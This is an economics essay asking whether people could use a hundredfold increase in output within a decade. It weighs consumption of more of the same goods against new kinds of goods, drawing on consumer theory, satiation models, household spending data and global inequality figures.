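# Could people consume a hundredfold increase in output within a decade? More of the same goods versus new kinds of goods

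## The question: where would a hundred times more output go?

Explosive growth means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. Some economists and AI researchers think AI could cause it once machines can do most of the work that people now do, because an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise and train workers. Most of the debate has been about supply, specifically how capable AI will become and whether energy, land or regulation would hold back production. There is also a question about demand. If the economy could produce many times more than it does now, would people have any use for the extra output?

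In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put that question to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in *AGI is still 30 years away*. Both had worked on AI forecasts at the research institute Epoch AI and had since founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Patel supposed an economy 100 times bigger "in a matter of a decade" and asked, "Where is all this extra output going? Who is consuming it?" He called it more a question than an objection.

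Erdil said people would want a lot more of what they already buy, though "maybe not quite 100X", since diminishing returns might set in before then. Besiroglu supported this by pointing to the gap between the average world income and the millions that some people enjoy. But he considered new kinds of goods more important, because he thought they were the main way consumption grew in the Industrial Revolution.

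Erdil's concession matters because, if extra units of the same goods stop being worth having before output grows a hundredfold, new kinds of goods have to make up the difference. On Patel's timetable, they have to do so within ten years.

The question had received little attention in print. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, slow automation and the limits set by physics. None of the nine is that people might not want the output. The closest is a preference for human-made goods, meaning goods buyers value partly because a person provides them. Computers play better chess than any human, yet people still pay to watch humans play. But that argument is about who provides a good, and someone who insists on human chess players could still want far more of everything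 else.

### How fast is a hundredfold in a decade?

Patel's figure is well beyond the usual threshold for explosive growth. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, used the term to mean growth of 30% a year, and put world growth since 1900 at about 3% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu use nearly the same threshold, but they require output in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a quick rebound after a disaster does not count.

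To increase 100-fold in ten years, output has to grow about 58% a year, doubling every 18 months. At 30% a year, it rises about 14-fold in ten years and takes 17.6 years to increase 100-fold.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Increase over ten years | Time to reach 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (recent rate) | 23 years | 1.3x | 156 years |
| 30% (explosive growth) | 2.6 years | 14x | 17.6 years |
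| 58% (Patel's question) | 1.5 years | 100x | 10 years |
| 100% (doubling every year) | 1 year | 1,024x | 6.6 years |

The bottom row is included because the subtitle of Patel's episode describes the economy doubling every year after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can stand in for human workers). Besiroglu gave a rough calculation behind it. An H100, a chip made for AI, cost around $30,000. By some estimates it performs about as many operations per second as a human brain. If it could run software as capable as a brain, it could earn something like an American wage, $50,000 to $100,000 a year, and pay for itself in under a year. Owners who spent the earnings on more chips would then double their stock about once a year.

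This calculation about production assumes that each new batch of chips will keep earning roughly what a human worker earns today, which means there must still be buyers for the work. Patel's question is about that assumption.

If population stays constant, a hundredfold increase in output means a hundredfold increase per person. Average world output per person, which Besiroglu rounds to $10,000 a year, would rise to $1 million. Population growth would barely change this, since at under 1% a year it adds less than a tenth over a decade. Erdil, comparing the prospect with China's boom, noted that AI would enlarge the workforce as well as the stock of machines, but that the added workers would be AIs. The number of workers would multiply while the number of human consumers stayed about the same.

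A hundredfold increase in a decade is a claim about both the level of output and the speed of reaching it. At 3% growth a year, the world economy would reach the same level by the 2180s. Erdil complained in the interview that economists respond to claims about growth rates with doubts about levels, asking how much better a haircut or a restaurant meal can get. He thought they would not raise the same doubt about slower growth that went on for longer. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks people could never use so much, but it does not address the worry that they could not get used to it in ten years.

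### Output, consumption and the two margins

Output is everything an economy produces for final use in a year. A loaf of bread counts, but the flour in it is not counted separately. Erdil and Besiroglu use the term to mean the figure that a competent statistical agency would report, including new products.

Leaving government aside, output goes to either consumption or investment. Consumption is what households use for their own benefit, such as meals, housing, medical care and holidays. Investment creates things that produce later output, such as factories, power stations and data centres. Output could therefore rise a hundredfold while consumption rose by less. Suppose, for illustration, that investment takes a quarter of output today and half after the boom. Consumption would then rise about 67-fold.

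Marginal utility is the benefit a person gets from one more unit of a good, or from one more dollar of spending. It normally falls as the person has more. For example, a sixth winter coat is much less useful than a second. Satiation is the point at which more of a good adds almost nothing. Erdil's "diminishing returns" need not mean satiation. A person whose marginal utility has fallen by nine-tenths still gains something from another unit and will take it if the price is low enough. People arguing about demand often start with the claim that extra goods matter less and less, then conclude that people will stop wanting them, which is a much stronger claim.

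Consumption can grow along two margins. On the intensive margin, people consume more of the kinds of goods they already buy. For example, someone who ate in a restaurant once a month starts going every week. On the extensive margin, people consume kinds of goods that did not exist before, or that they did not buy before. A new good, in this sense, does something that no quantity of the older products could do, as the first smartphone did things that no number of landline telephones and paper maps could. A large enough improvement in quality also counts as a new good.

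A poor household's first car falls between the two categories, because it is new to the household even though cars have existed for more than a century. When Besiroglu compares average incomes with those of the rich, he counts the whole gap as intensive because he treats everything on sale today as an existing good, though for the household part of that gap is variety.

A hundredfold increase in output sounds stranger if people imagine more of the same goods than if they imagine new kinds of goods. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, wrote that explosive growth would mean "massive increases in consumption of food, energy, housing, and the rest". That suggests a family with a hundred times as much dinner to eat. Besiroglu was picturing something closer to the difference between the goods of 1700 and those of today.

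Some authors use "intensive margin" more broadly, for all growth per person, including new goods. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Philip Trammell said modern growth was all about the intensive margin, which he explained as "more and different kinds of things per person". He was contrasting it with the pre-industrial economy, in which growth mostly meant more people. A smartphone therefore belongs to the intensive margin in his usage, but to the extensive margin in Erdil and Besiroglu's. Their narrower use of "intensive" suits the question of who would consume the output, because their answer depends on new goods being different from more of the old ones.

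### Four objections in one question

"Who is consuming it?" can express at least four different doubts, which people often confuse. For example, people may want endlessly more goods but have no income to buy them, or they may have plenty of income but prefer more free time.

One doubt is that appetites are finite. The best-known statement of this doubt is in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930). The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and thought this might be enough to bring the economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, within sight of a solution. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because meeting them would put them above their neighbours. He thought absolute needs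 might be met quite soon, but allowed that relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with living standards. Patel's figure is more than ten times the eightfold rise Keynes considered. Testing this doubt requires evidence on how much people benefit from extra goods when they already have many, and on whether new goods revive an appetite that old ones have satisfied.

Another doubt is that even if people always wanted more of something, their spending would shift to goods whose supply grows slowly. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, illustrates this with an economy that at first produces only food, whose output grows 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows 1% a year. As food becomes abundant, its marginal utility collapses and spending shifts to quartets. The economy's measured growth then falls towards 1%, even though everyone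 still wants more and is better off for having the music.

Patel raised a version of this doubt with Erdil and Besiroglu right after asking about consumption. They accepted the mechanism but said that no particular growth rate follows from it without knowing how large the slow-growing part of the economy is and how readily buyers replace one good with another as prices change. The relevant evidence is therefore how buyers changed their spending when particular goods became cheap. That evidence is limited. When Patel returned to the subject in June 2026 with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Imas said that economists do not have the data on how strongly consumer demand responds to prices.

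The people who want more goods may also be unable to pay for them. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks, "Who will buy the increased output?" and uses a parable to examine the question. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners of nets and ladders, and everyone lives on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants no more than 10 of each a day. Then machines take over the fishing and harvesting. The workers earn nothing and so buy nothing, the owners still eat 200 items a day between them, and machines that could supply 10,000 stand mostly idle.

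Capacity sits idle in the parable only because the workers who want more goods have no income to pay for them, and the owners who have the income don't want anything more. If the owners wanted yachts, or more machines for some other purpose, the idle capacity would have a use. The income doubt therefore depends on who would own the machines, what taxes and transfers would do, and what fraction of an extra dollar households at different incomes spend. It doesn't depend on how much the workers would enjoy another coconut, since they plainly would enjoy one.

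Lastly, people might take their gains as leisure. Keynes expected this too, and suggested three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work. People who cut their hours may still want plenty of goods but want free time more. This would prevent a hundredfold increase in output only if production still depended on the hours people choose to work, which Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to change. The relevant evidence is how working hours changed as countries grew richer, and what people did with the time they gained.

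## What consumer theory says about satiation and new goods

Erdil was appealing to diminishing returns when he allowed that people might not want quite a hundred times more of what they already buy. Economists describe diminishing returns with a utility function, a formula that gives a number for how well off a consumer is at each level of consumption. The number rises with consumption, but by less and less. Whether a hundredfold increase is worth having depends on how quickly these gains shrink and whether new kinds of goods become available.

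### Logarithmic and bounded utility

Economists often model utility as the logarithm of consumption. Marginal utility then equals one divided by consumption, so a hundredfold increase in consumption cuts it to one-hundredth. An extra $100 would be worth as much to someone consuming $1 million a year as an extra $1 is to someone consuming $10,000.

Although marginal utility falls steeply as consumption rises, logarithmic utility has no ceiling. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so going from $10,000 to $1 million a year adds as much utility as going from $100 to $10,000. If this formula is right, a hundredfold increase would be very valuable, and so would another one after it.

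Logarithmic utility belongs to a family of formulas in which one number, θ (theta), sets how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. Multiplying consumption by 100 divides marginal utility by 100 to the power θ. Setting θ to 1 gives logarithmic utility. When θ is above 1, utility is bounded, meaning that it approaches a ceiling but never reaches it, however much the consumer spends. At θ = 2, for example, a hundredfold increase in consumption divides marginal utility by 10,000 and gives the consumer 99% of the utility they still had to gain.

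Trammell argues in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that there is a ceiling on the value of having more of the same goods. The essay is about whether people will still earn much of the world's income after full automation. He imagines everyone owning warehouses of luxury cars, clothes, appliances and fresh food, with robots that cook better than the best chefs. He thinks anyone who likes concerts even a little would then prefer one concert ticket to another doubling of everything else. Under logarithmic utility, they might never prefer the ticket, because every doubling adds the same utility.

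The thought experiment rests on intuition, but people are already in roughly this position for a few goods. Trammell points out elsewhere that anyone can open as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like. Readers have no use for extra copies and spend their money on new books.

Some wants may be unlimited, and the Forethought essay lists philanthropy and extra years of life as candidates. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, guessed that utility from today's goods is bounded. The physicist Jess Riedel replied that output would still grow rapidly as long as some people wanted things like planet-sized computers or voyages to other galaxies. Riedel may be right about total output, but Patel had asked who would consume it all, and such projects would not make everyone else want to consume more.

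### The same increase with and without new goods

The Forethought essay contains a simple formula that separates the quantity of goods from the range of goods. One way to derive it is to suppose that there are N goods, all equally costly to make, and that x units of any one of them give utility of 1 − e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. This is zero when x is zero and gets very close to 1 once x reaches five or so. Someone with total consumption K does best to spread it evenly, taking K/N of each good. Adding up over all N goods gives:

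u = N(1 − e^(−K/N))

N is both the number of goods and the utility ceiling. When K = N, the consumer has one unit of each good and utility is 63% of the ceiling. If K then grows a hundredfold while N stays fixed, utility rises by only 58%, which brings it essentially to the ceiling. Most of that increase in K adds almost nothing, since a fivefold increase would already have raised utility by 57%.

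If N also rises 100-fold, the consumer has one unit each of a hundred times as many goods, and utility rises 100-fold. Marginal utility doesn't change, so the consumer wants the next unit as much as before. The table shows the results for intermediate increases in N.

| Growth in the range of goods while consumption grows 100x | Growth in utility | Marginal utility as a share of its starting value |
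|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6x | practically zero |
| 2x | 3.2x | practically zero |
| 10x | 16x | 0.01% |
| 18x | 28x | 1% |
| 50x | 68x | 37% |
| 100x | 100x | 100% |

Extra output can be worth something even if the range of goods grows more slowly than consumption. If consumption grows a hundredfold and the range grows 18-fold, marginal utility falls to 1% of its starting value, as it would under logarithmic utility. But if the range only doubles, nearly all of the extra consumption is worthless.

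These numbers depend on where the consumer starts. With no new goods, a hundredfold increase would raise utility about tenfold for someone who begins with a tenth of a unit of each good, but only 5% for someone who begins with three units of each. The formula therefore implies much larger proportional gains for poor households than for rich ones. The numbers also depend on the exponential curve, which flattens abruptly. On the θ = 2 curve, a hundredfold increase without new goods leaves marginal utility at a ten-thousandth of its old value, which is low but still far above the table's top row.

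The formula also treats every new good as equal in value to the old ones and independent of them, though real new goods often make old ones better or worse. It assumes that consuming takes no time and that new goods cost nothing to invent. Saying that "utility rises 100-fold" also requires a meaningful zero, which here is the utility of consuming nothing. Consumer theory ordinarily uses utility only to rank options, so the middle column should not be read as a forecast of happiness. The last column is more meaningful because it determines whether people would give up, for example, an hour of free time to get more goods.

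### No number of horses

Economists in any period can study only the goods that exist in that period. In a recorded talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell illustrated this problem with the Golden Horde, a successor to Genghis Khan's empire. If horses had been its only consumption good, its economists would have found that utility rises with the number of horses but only towards a ceiling. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else. On a single scale of consumption covering both societies, the American's consumption would therefore have to count as more than an infinite number of horses.

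A person with a million horses would be a khan, whose power and prestige might make up for the lack of medicine. Trammell therefore supposes that everyone has a million horses, so that a middle-class member of the Horde remains middle class. His intuition is that the modern American is still better off. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and the growth economist Charles Jones (2026) cite a case that relies less on intuition. The banker Nathan Rothschild was enormously wealthy, but he died of an infection in 1836, before there were antibiotics for him to buy.

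Economists usually price a new good by asking how much extra income a person would need to be equally well off without it. This works for a loaf of bread twice the usual size, since the person can buy two ordinary loaves instead. It fails for a member of the Golden Horde who could spend the extra income only on horses, because no amount would be enough. Trammell concludes that better inflation statistics would not solve this problem.

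He makes a similar comparison in the Forethought essay. Economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would eventually earn all of the country's income, because people would get better at producing horses, cheese and yurts and would tire of them, while a song would take as much work as ever. A thousand years later, almost all income still comes from things other than songs. The prediction would have been wrong mainly because it assumed that no new kinds of goods would appear.

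Modern estimates of utility can go wrong for the same reason. Trammell describes the usual procedure in *Utility Growth and the VSL*. Economists first estimate the shape of the utility curve, often from how people treat financial risk, and then apply it to the growth of consumption. The curve reflects what people would do with more money given the goods now on sale. Later consumers will have other things to buy, so their marginal utility at the same level of consumption will be at least as high and probably higher. The estimate therefore understates what they can gain. Trammell and Jones find a large difference in a rough calculation based on how much people pay to avoid a risk of death.

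Saving behaviour offers some support for the idea that new goods slow satiation. Many people hold safe bonds even though stocks pay far more on average, as if their marginal utility fell steeply with wealth. Yet people also save for a future in which they expect to be richer anyway, as if marginal utility fell only gently. Both can be true if marginal utility falls steeply with the goods available at any one time, but new goods keep making extra spending more valuable. Trammell doesn't claim that this is the main explanation. People may also develop expensive habits as they get richer, or want to keep up with neighbours who are getting richer too.

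Suppose that θ is 4 at any one time, that consumption per person grows 2% a year and that the range of goods grows 1.5% a year. After about 230 years, consumption is up 100-fold and the range 32-fold. In Trammell's model, marginal utility has then fallen 100-fold, as it would under logarithmic utility. If consumption had grown as much with no new goods, marginal utility would have fallen 100 million-fold. An economist who looked only at those 230 years would conclude that utility is logarithmic, and would badly overestimate the benefit of a hundredfold increase that arrived before inventors had time to respond.

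### Love of variety

Most growth models cannot represent the horse problem. They use a method that Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz introduced in 1977 and Paul Romer brought into growth theory in 1990. (Romer's varieties were machines used in production, but later models apply the same mathematics to consumer goods.) Consumers in these models have a "love of variety", meaning they prefer a little of many goods to a lot of a few. But the goods are substitutes, so enough of any one of them makes up for the absence of the rest.

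When the elasticity of substitution between goods is 2, the formula reduces to the number of goods multiplied by the total quantity consumed. Someone who loses access to half the goods can make up for it by consuming four times as much of each of the others, which doubles the total quantity. If the total quantity rises 100-fold, the formula's value rises 100-fold with no new goods, and 10,000-fold if the number of goods also grows 100-fold. Under this formula, people can always benefit from more output, even if invention stops.

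These models also assume homothetic preferences, which means that rich and poor people spend the same share of their budgets on any given good. This rules out goods that people stop wanting more of as they get richer. Economists make the assumption because it lets them combine all goods into a single quantity called consumption. But anyone who uses such a model to show that demand will keep up with supply has assumed the conclusion.

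In Trammell's own model the elasticity of substitution is below 1, so no quantity of some goods makes up for lacking the others. He accepts that the real economy contains both close substitutes, such as different flavours of soft drink, and goods like antibiotics, which were not a close substitute for anything Rothschild could buy. In calculating the utility ceiling, N should count only goods that are not close substitutes for one another. N must therefore grow more slowly than the number of products in the shops, perhaps much more slowly.

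### Ranked wants

Other economists assume that people satisfy their wants in order, starting with necessities and moving on to luxuries as they can afford them. Kiminori Matsuyama built a model of this kind in 2002, and Reto Foellmi and Josef Zweimüller built another in 2006 in which growth comes from the invention of new goods. A new good starts as a luxury that the rich buy first, and it later spreads to everyone else.

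*Transforming Luxuries into Necessities* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used data from 40,000 to 60,000 American households that scanned the barcodes of their purchases between 2004 and 2016. Products tended to arrive at high prices and sell mainly to high-income households, then reach poorer ones as prices fell and competitors entered. The data cover groceries, toiletries and general merchandise, so they don't show whether anything as different as a car or an antibiotic would follow the same sequence.

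If invention stops in a model of ranked wants, the rich are the first to satisfy every want on the list. Extra output remains useful until poorer households, who are working through the same list, have done so too. If invention merely lags behind production, the rich run out of wants for as long as the lag lasts, while everyone else continues to catch up. Ranked wants therefore fit both parts of Besiroglu's answer to Patel. Consumption can grow at first as average households catch up with rich ones, but further growth requires new goods.

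In a related 2002 model by Masanao Aoki and Hiroshi Yoshikawa, demand for each new good grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. Saint-Paul notes in *Secular Satiation* (2017) that this is not satiation in the strict sense, because people in the model always want somewhat more of each good. Even so, if new goods stop arriving, growth in demand fades as demand for the newest existing goods levels off.

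In these accounts, inventors have to keep adding new goods. *Engel's Treadmill* (Bohr, Mestieri and Yavuz, 2023) offers a reason why they might work on the goods people increasingly want. As incomes rise, people shift their spending towards goods that richer households favour, and research shifts towards those goods too. That research raises incomes further, which shifts spending again. The economy as a whole grows steadily, even though individual sectors keep rising and falling. If research failed to follow spending, people would increasingly want goods that nobody was learning to make more cheaply, and growth would slow.

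### Would a market supply the new goods?

Demand for new kinds of goods does not guarantee that anyone will profit from supplying them. In Saint-Paul's model, people can have enough of any one good but always benefit from more kinds of goods. Suppose there are 100 goods and no one wants more than one unit of each. Producers could make about 1% less of each and use the resources to make one unit of a 101st. Under Saint-Paul's formula, the gain from the new good is about 100 times the combined loss from the others, because the last bit of each old good was worth almost nothing. A planner who cared about consumers would never leave them satiated and would always put resources into more invention.

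A market might not develop new goods even when people are satiated with the old ones. In the model, the price of a new good depends on what it costs to produce, so an inventor must charge far less than the good is worth to people who are tired of everything else. The inventor must also pay the going rate for resources, even though using them to make more of the old goods would benefit nobody. Invention can therefore look unprofitable when it would do the most good, and the economy can stay satiated indefinitely.

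The same economy may avoid the trap, depending on what people expect. If they expect many new goods, they save more to afford them. The extra saving lowers interest rates, which makes invention cheaper to finance, and the new goods arrive. Expecting few new goods has the opposite effect. In a version where people choose their working hours and productivity keeps rising, Saint-Paul finds that the economy can become either a "consumer society" with steady hours or a "leisure society" in which people work less and less and output grows more slowly.

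The Forethought essay gives reasons to expect markets to do better than this. Americans drink many times more soda per person than they did a century ago, but Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today. Rival companies kept introducing new drinks instead of making ever more of one, because a firm that makes too much of a single product drives down its own price. Trammell argues that as existing goods become abundant, people will pay more for something different, so the reward for inventing it grows.

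I find no contradiction between the soda market and Saint-Paul's trap, since soda drinkers still had plenty of other things to spend money on.

Saint-Paul's trap applies only when consumers have had enough of every good at once, and most people today are very far from that point. It becomes relevant if production of existing goods grows much faster than new goods are invented, as it might in the economy Patel described.

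### Why research could take a growing share

If more of the same goods cannot replace new kinds of goods, a richer economy has a reason to spend more of its resources on inventing things. The Forethought essay adds this to the earlier formula by splitting capital (machines and other productive equipment) into a part used for research, which widens the range of goods, and a part used to make the goods already invented. Having a lot of one does not make up for having little of the other.

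The best split of capital between production and research depends on how much research widens the range of goods. If doubling research doubles the range, production and research can grow in step. If ideas get harder to find, so that doubling research less than doubles the range, growing in step would leave people with too much of each good. Moving capital from production into research is then better, and research's share of capital rises towards 100% as the economy grows.

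Suppose, for illustration, that the range of goods grows with the square root of research, so that doubling research widens the range by 41%. With one unit of capital, consumers get the most utility when about 32% of it goes into research. The best share rises to about 74% with 100 units and about 95% with 10,000. When capital grows from one unit to 100, the output of consumption goods rises only about 39-fold, the range of goods 15-fold and utility 21-fold. Much of the extra output would then go into developing new goods.

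Research has taken a growing share of the economy, as this account predicts, but there are other possible reasons. In the interview with Epoch AI, Trammell described work by the economist James Bessen and a co-author suggesting that firms increasingly spend research money on taking customers from one another. He said that if Amazon had never existed, people might have shopped at Walmart and been only slightly worse off. Such spending raises the research share without raising the utility ceiling.

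The premise that ideas are getting harder to find is also in dispute. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that firms now get more patents for each unit of research, while the growth they achieve apart from their patents has declined. But a patent may cover a cheaper way to make an old product, so patent counts are a poor guide to how quickly the range of goods is widening.

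### Can the range of goods keep pace?

Theory shows why this question matters but can't answer it, because in most of these models the economist assumes how readily research produces new goods, and that assumption largely determines whether people end up satiated.

There is evidence that invention responds to demand. *The unequal gains from product innovations*, Xavier Jaravel's study of American retail, used shifts in the population's age and income to separate changes in demand from changes in supply. It found that firms introduced more new products where demand grew faster. But most new products in shops are variations on old ones, and the changes in demand were tiny compared with a hundredfold increase.

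In the Forethought essay, Trammell concludes that utility will not reach a hard limit for an extremely long time, because new goods have a long record of lifting earlier ceilings and advanced AI could invent a vast number of things. He is less sure about the balance between variety and quantity along the way, and writes that he has "no idea" how people would weigh the two after 25 years of growth at 30% a year. Researchers who work on new goods are not improving the production of old ones, so adding new goods faster can slow growth in the quantity of each good.

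Patel's ten years leave much less time. In the worked example, the range of goods had to grow 18-fold for the marginal value of consumption, after a hundredfold increase, to match what logarithmic utility implies. To do that in a decade, the range would have to widen by about a third every year, counting only goods that do something no quantity of the older ones could do.

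## What the spending of richer and poorer households shows

How quickly new kinds of goods are needed depends on how far people are from having all they want of existing goods. Besiroglu thought most people were very far from that point, and told Patel that even people with millions of dollars still seem to benefit from having more. If he is right, most of humanity could consume many times more just by catching up with people who are already rich.

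### How big is the gap?

Tom Davidson made the same argument with figures in an email exchange with Dietrich Vollrath, a growth economist who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth. Davidson took average world income to be about a sixth of the US average, so bringing everyone up to the US average would absorb a sixfold increase in output. Some people have incomes 10 to 1,000 times the US average, and matching those incomes for everyone would absorb a 60-fold to 6,000-fold increase. On these figures, a hundredfold increase would give the average person about 17 times what the average American has today.

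The ratio has hardly changed since. The International Monetary Fund projects world output per person of $14,554 in 2025, according to Statistics Times' *Gross World Product per capita* (2025). Statistics Times' *GDP per capita of United States* (2026) gives the American figure as $89,599, which is a little over six times as much. The ratio was the same in 2024, when American output per person was $85,810, according to World Bank data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for United States* (2025).

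But these figures convert currencies at market exchange rates, which exaggerates the gap in consumption because rents, haircuts and many other things cost less in poor countries. Adjusted for prices, world output per person is about $26,000, according to Statistics Times, and the American average is only 3.5 times as high. Raising the world average to the American level would therefore take a 3.5-fold increase. To consume a hundredfold increase, the average person would have to reach 29 times today's American average.

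Most of the increase therefore has to come from people catching up with rich people rather than with rich countries. The World Inequality Report's *Global Economic Inequality* gives income figures for the world's 5.6 billion adults in 2025 that imply an average of about $30,000 each.

| If every adult had the income of... | Income per year | Multiple of today's average |
|---|---|---|
| someone just inside the top 10% | $65,500 | 2.2x |
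| the average member of the top 10% | $159,300 | 5.3x |
| someone just inside the top 1% | $250,300 | 8.3x |
| the average member of the top 1% | about $600,000 | 20x |
| the average member of the top 0.1% | about $2.4 million | 80x |
| the average member of the top one in a million | $248 million | about 8,300x |

A hundredfold increase would raise the average to $3 million, more than the top 0.1% receive on average today. So the people Besiroglu had in mind exist, but they make up less than a thousandth of the world's adults.

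The gap in consumption is smaller than the gap in income. According to the World Inequality Report, the top 10% receive 31 times as much income per head as the bottom half. In *The present and future of global inequality*, Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman (2026) estimate that the top 10% consume only 18 times as much per head, and that the bottom half accounts for 12% of world consumption. Bringing everyone up to the average of the top 10% would therefore raise world consumption about 4.3-fold. The top 1% now account for less than the bottom half's 12%, so bringing everyone up to their average would raise world consumption less than 12-fold. Household surveys tend to miss the very rich, so the true figures may be higher, but they would have to be many times higher to approach a hundredfold increase.

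All these calculations also assume that the extra output goes to whoever has least until everyone has the same amount. The person in the middle of the world distribution has $290 a month, according to Our World in Data's *Economic Inequality*. If every income instead rose a hundredfold, that person would have about $350,000 a year, which many people already spend. But the top 10% would still receive 53% of all income, an average of $16 million each, so more than half of the new output would go to people with incomes that are extremely rare today.

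### Bezos's refrigerators

Vollrath argued in his review that demand would hold back growth, since people who can afford more refrigerators don't accumulate ten or twelve of them. He accepted that poor countries' need to catch up was a good reply. Billions of people are still short of the durable goods that people in rich countries take for granted, so the effects he described might be small. But he pointed out that growth of 30% a year would soon close the gap. A sixfold increase takes about seven years at that rate, and less than four at the rate in Patel's question.

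Vollrath did not accept the comparison with the rich. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had roughly 60,000 times Vollrath's wealth, and Vollrath guessed that the ratio of their incomes was similar. But Bezos did not own 60,000 times as many refrigerators or cars, though his houses might be worth 60,000 times as much. Vollrath argued that Bezos put most of his income back into investments and spent the rest on goods that are expensive because they take a lot of labour to make. His example was a suit made from yarn that Peruvian villagers had spun by hand, which might be wonderful to wear but was "a disaster in terms of labor productivity".

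Davidson agreed that Bezos buys such goods but was unsure how this affected the argument. If everyone consumed what Bezos consumes and prices stayed the same, average consumption would rise to Bezos's level, whatever the goods were.

Vollrath granted this about consumption, but he was concerned with productivity, the amount an economy makes from each unit of input. In his example, 99 people each consume one unit of goods, which takes one unit of input to make, and Bezos consumes 10,000 units, each of which takes two units of input. The economy makes 10,099 units from 20,099 units of input. If all 100 people consumed like Bezos, it would make a million units from two million units of input. People would have far more, but productivity would be slightly lower.

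In the example, average consumption rises 99-fold, almost exactly the increase that Patel asked about, and the inputs have to rise by about as much. People could not work that many more hours, but if machines could supply the inputs, this would be the kind of growth that Erdil and Besiroglu expect. So whether consumption could rise this much depends a lot on how much of what the rich buy has to be made by people. Vollrath thought that low productivity was the whole point of much of it, because nobody can mass-produce a bespoke suit. But a machine that cut every suit to its wearer's measurements would provide the fit, even though villagers would no longer make the suits.

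Vollrath at first put the chance of explosive growth in world output at about zero. By the end of the exchange he still expected the shift towards labour-intensive goods to slow productivity growth and eventually stop it, but he accepted that this might not happen until 100 or 1,000 times today's level, decades or centuries from now. He also made an exception for health, writing that people will probably always want to be a little healthier, whereas he would not always want more butlers. A limit at 100 times today's level would allow all of Patel's increase, but not on Patel's timetable.

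### Where Engel curves bend

Data on ordinary households can test some of this. An Engel curve relates a household's income to its spending on a given good. In 1857, the statistician Ernst Engel observed that poorer families spend a larger share of their budgets on food, and economists have kept finding the same pattern. *The Saturation of Household Spending Diversity* (Chai, Kiedaisch and Rohde, 2023) reports it in British surveys from 1990 to 2015.

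A fall in a good's share of the household budget as income rises is weak evidence of satiation. If income rises fourfold and food's share falls from 40% to 20%, spending on food still doubles. Spending on a good stops rising only when its share falls in proportion to the rise in income.

Economists often model a good's share of the budget as a linear function of the logarithm of total spending. Banks, Blundell and Lewbel, in *Quadratic Engel Curves and Consumer Demand*, found that a linear function does not fit a long series of household surveys, and that the formula also needs a squared term. With that term, the same good can be a luxury for poorer households, whose budget share for it rises with income, and a necessity for richer ones, whose share falls.

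A straight line could not describe a hundredfold increase in spending. Suppose that food takes 30% of a budget, and that its share falls by five percentage points each time total spending doubles. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, which would take the share below zero. The line must bend at some point, but we can't find that point from a formula fitted to today's households. Adding a squared term improves the fit for those households, but the formula can be just as wrong far outside the range of the data.

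### Better goods

Counting refrigerators ignores the difference between cheap and expensive ones. In *Quantifying Quality Growth*, Bils and Klenow (2000) studied 66 kinds of durable goods in American household surveys from 1980 to 1996. For each kind, they estimated how the number of items a household bought and the price it paid per item rose with its consumption of non-durable goods and services. A household that consumed twice as much as another typically paid about 76% more for a durable good of the same kind. Of the extra that richer households spent on these goods, 56% came from paying more per item and 44% from buying more items.

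The split varied widely between goods. Households with 10% more to spend paid about 10% more for a car, a rug or a piece of jewellery, but at most 2.5% more for a vacuum cleaner, a sewing machine or a microwave oven. Bils and Klenow also checked whether the price households paid stopped rising above some level of consumption, and found no distinct pattern of ceilings.

If those relations held up to a hundredfold increase, people would buy cars a hundred times as expensive as today's and vacuum cleaners about three times as expensive. But that extrapolates far beyond most of the data, since about 88% of the observations came from households within a range where the highest consumption was only 2.7 times the lowest.

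Price is also an imperfect guide to how much better a good is for its owner. Bils and Klenow define quality so that a good at twice the price has twice the quality, which suited their purpose of correcting inflation statistics. But a diamond may cost more because it is rare, and a rug because someone knotted it by hand, which is close to what Vollrath was describing. Bils and Klenow's result still weakens Vollrath's use of refrigerators, because when richer households spend more on durable goods, counting the items misses more than half of the increase.

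### More kinds of goods

Chai and colleagues measured how varied British households' spending was by counting the kinds of goods they bought, using a list of more than 200 categories. The number rose steeply with income among poorer households but levelled off above a certain income.

This apparent satiation with variety may come from the survey's design, which could not have shown unlimited growth. Its list of categories was fixed, so a household that replaced a basic phone with a much more capable one might not have added a category. Households recorded everyday purchases for only two weeks, which limited how many kinds they could report. The researchers also dropped households with incomes more than three standard deviations above the average, so the results don't cover the very rich.

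What households did after the number levelled off is more interesting. Chai and colleagues measured how evenly each household spread its budget, using entropy:

E = −Σ s ln(s)

Entropy measures how evenly a household spreads its spending across categories. It is calculated as −Σ s ln s, where s is the share of spending that goes to each category. A household that spends everything on one category has an entropy of zero. With three categories, an even split gives 1.10, while a split of 80%, 10% and 10% gives 0.64. Entropy rose with income among poorer households but fell with income among richer ones, whose spending became more concentrated again.

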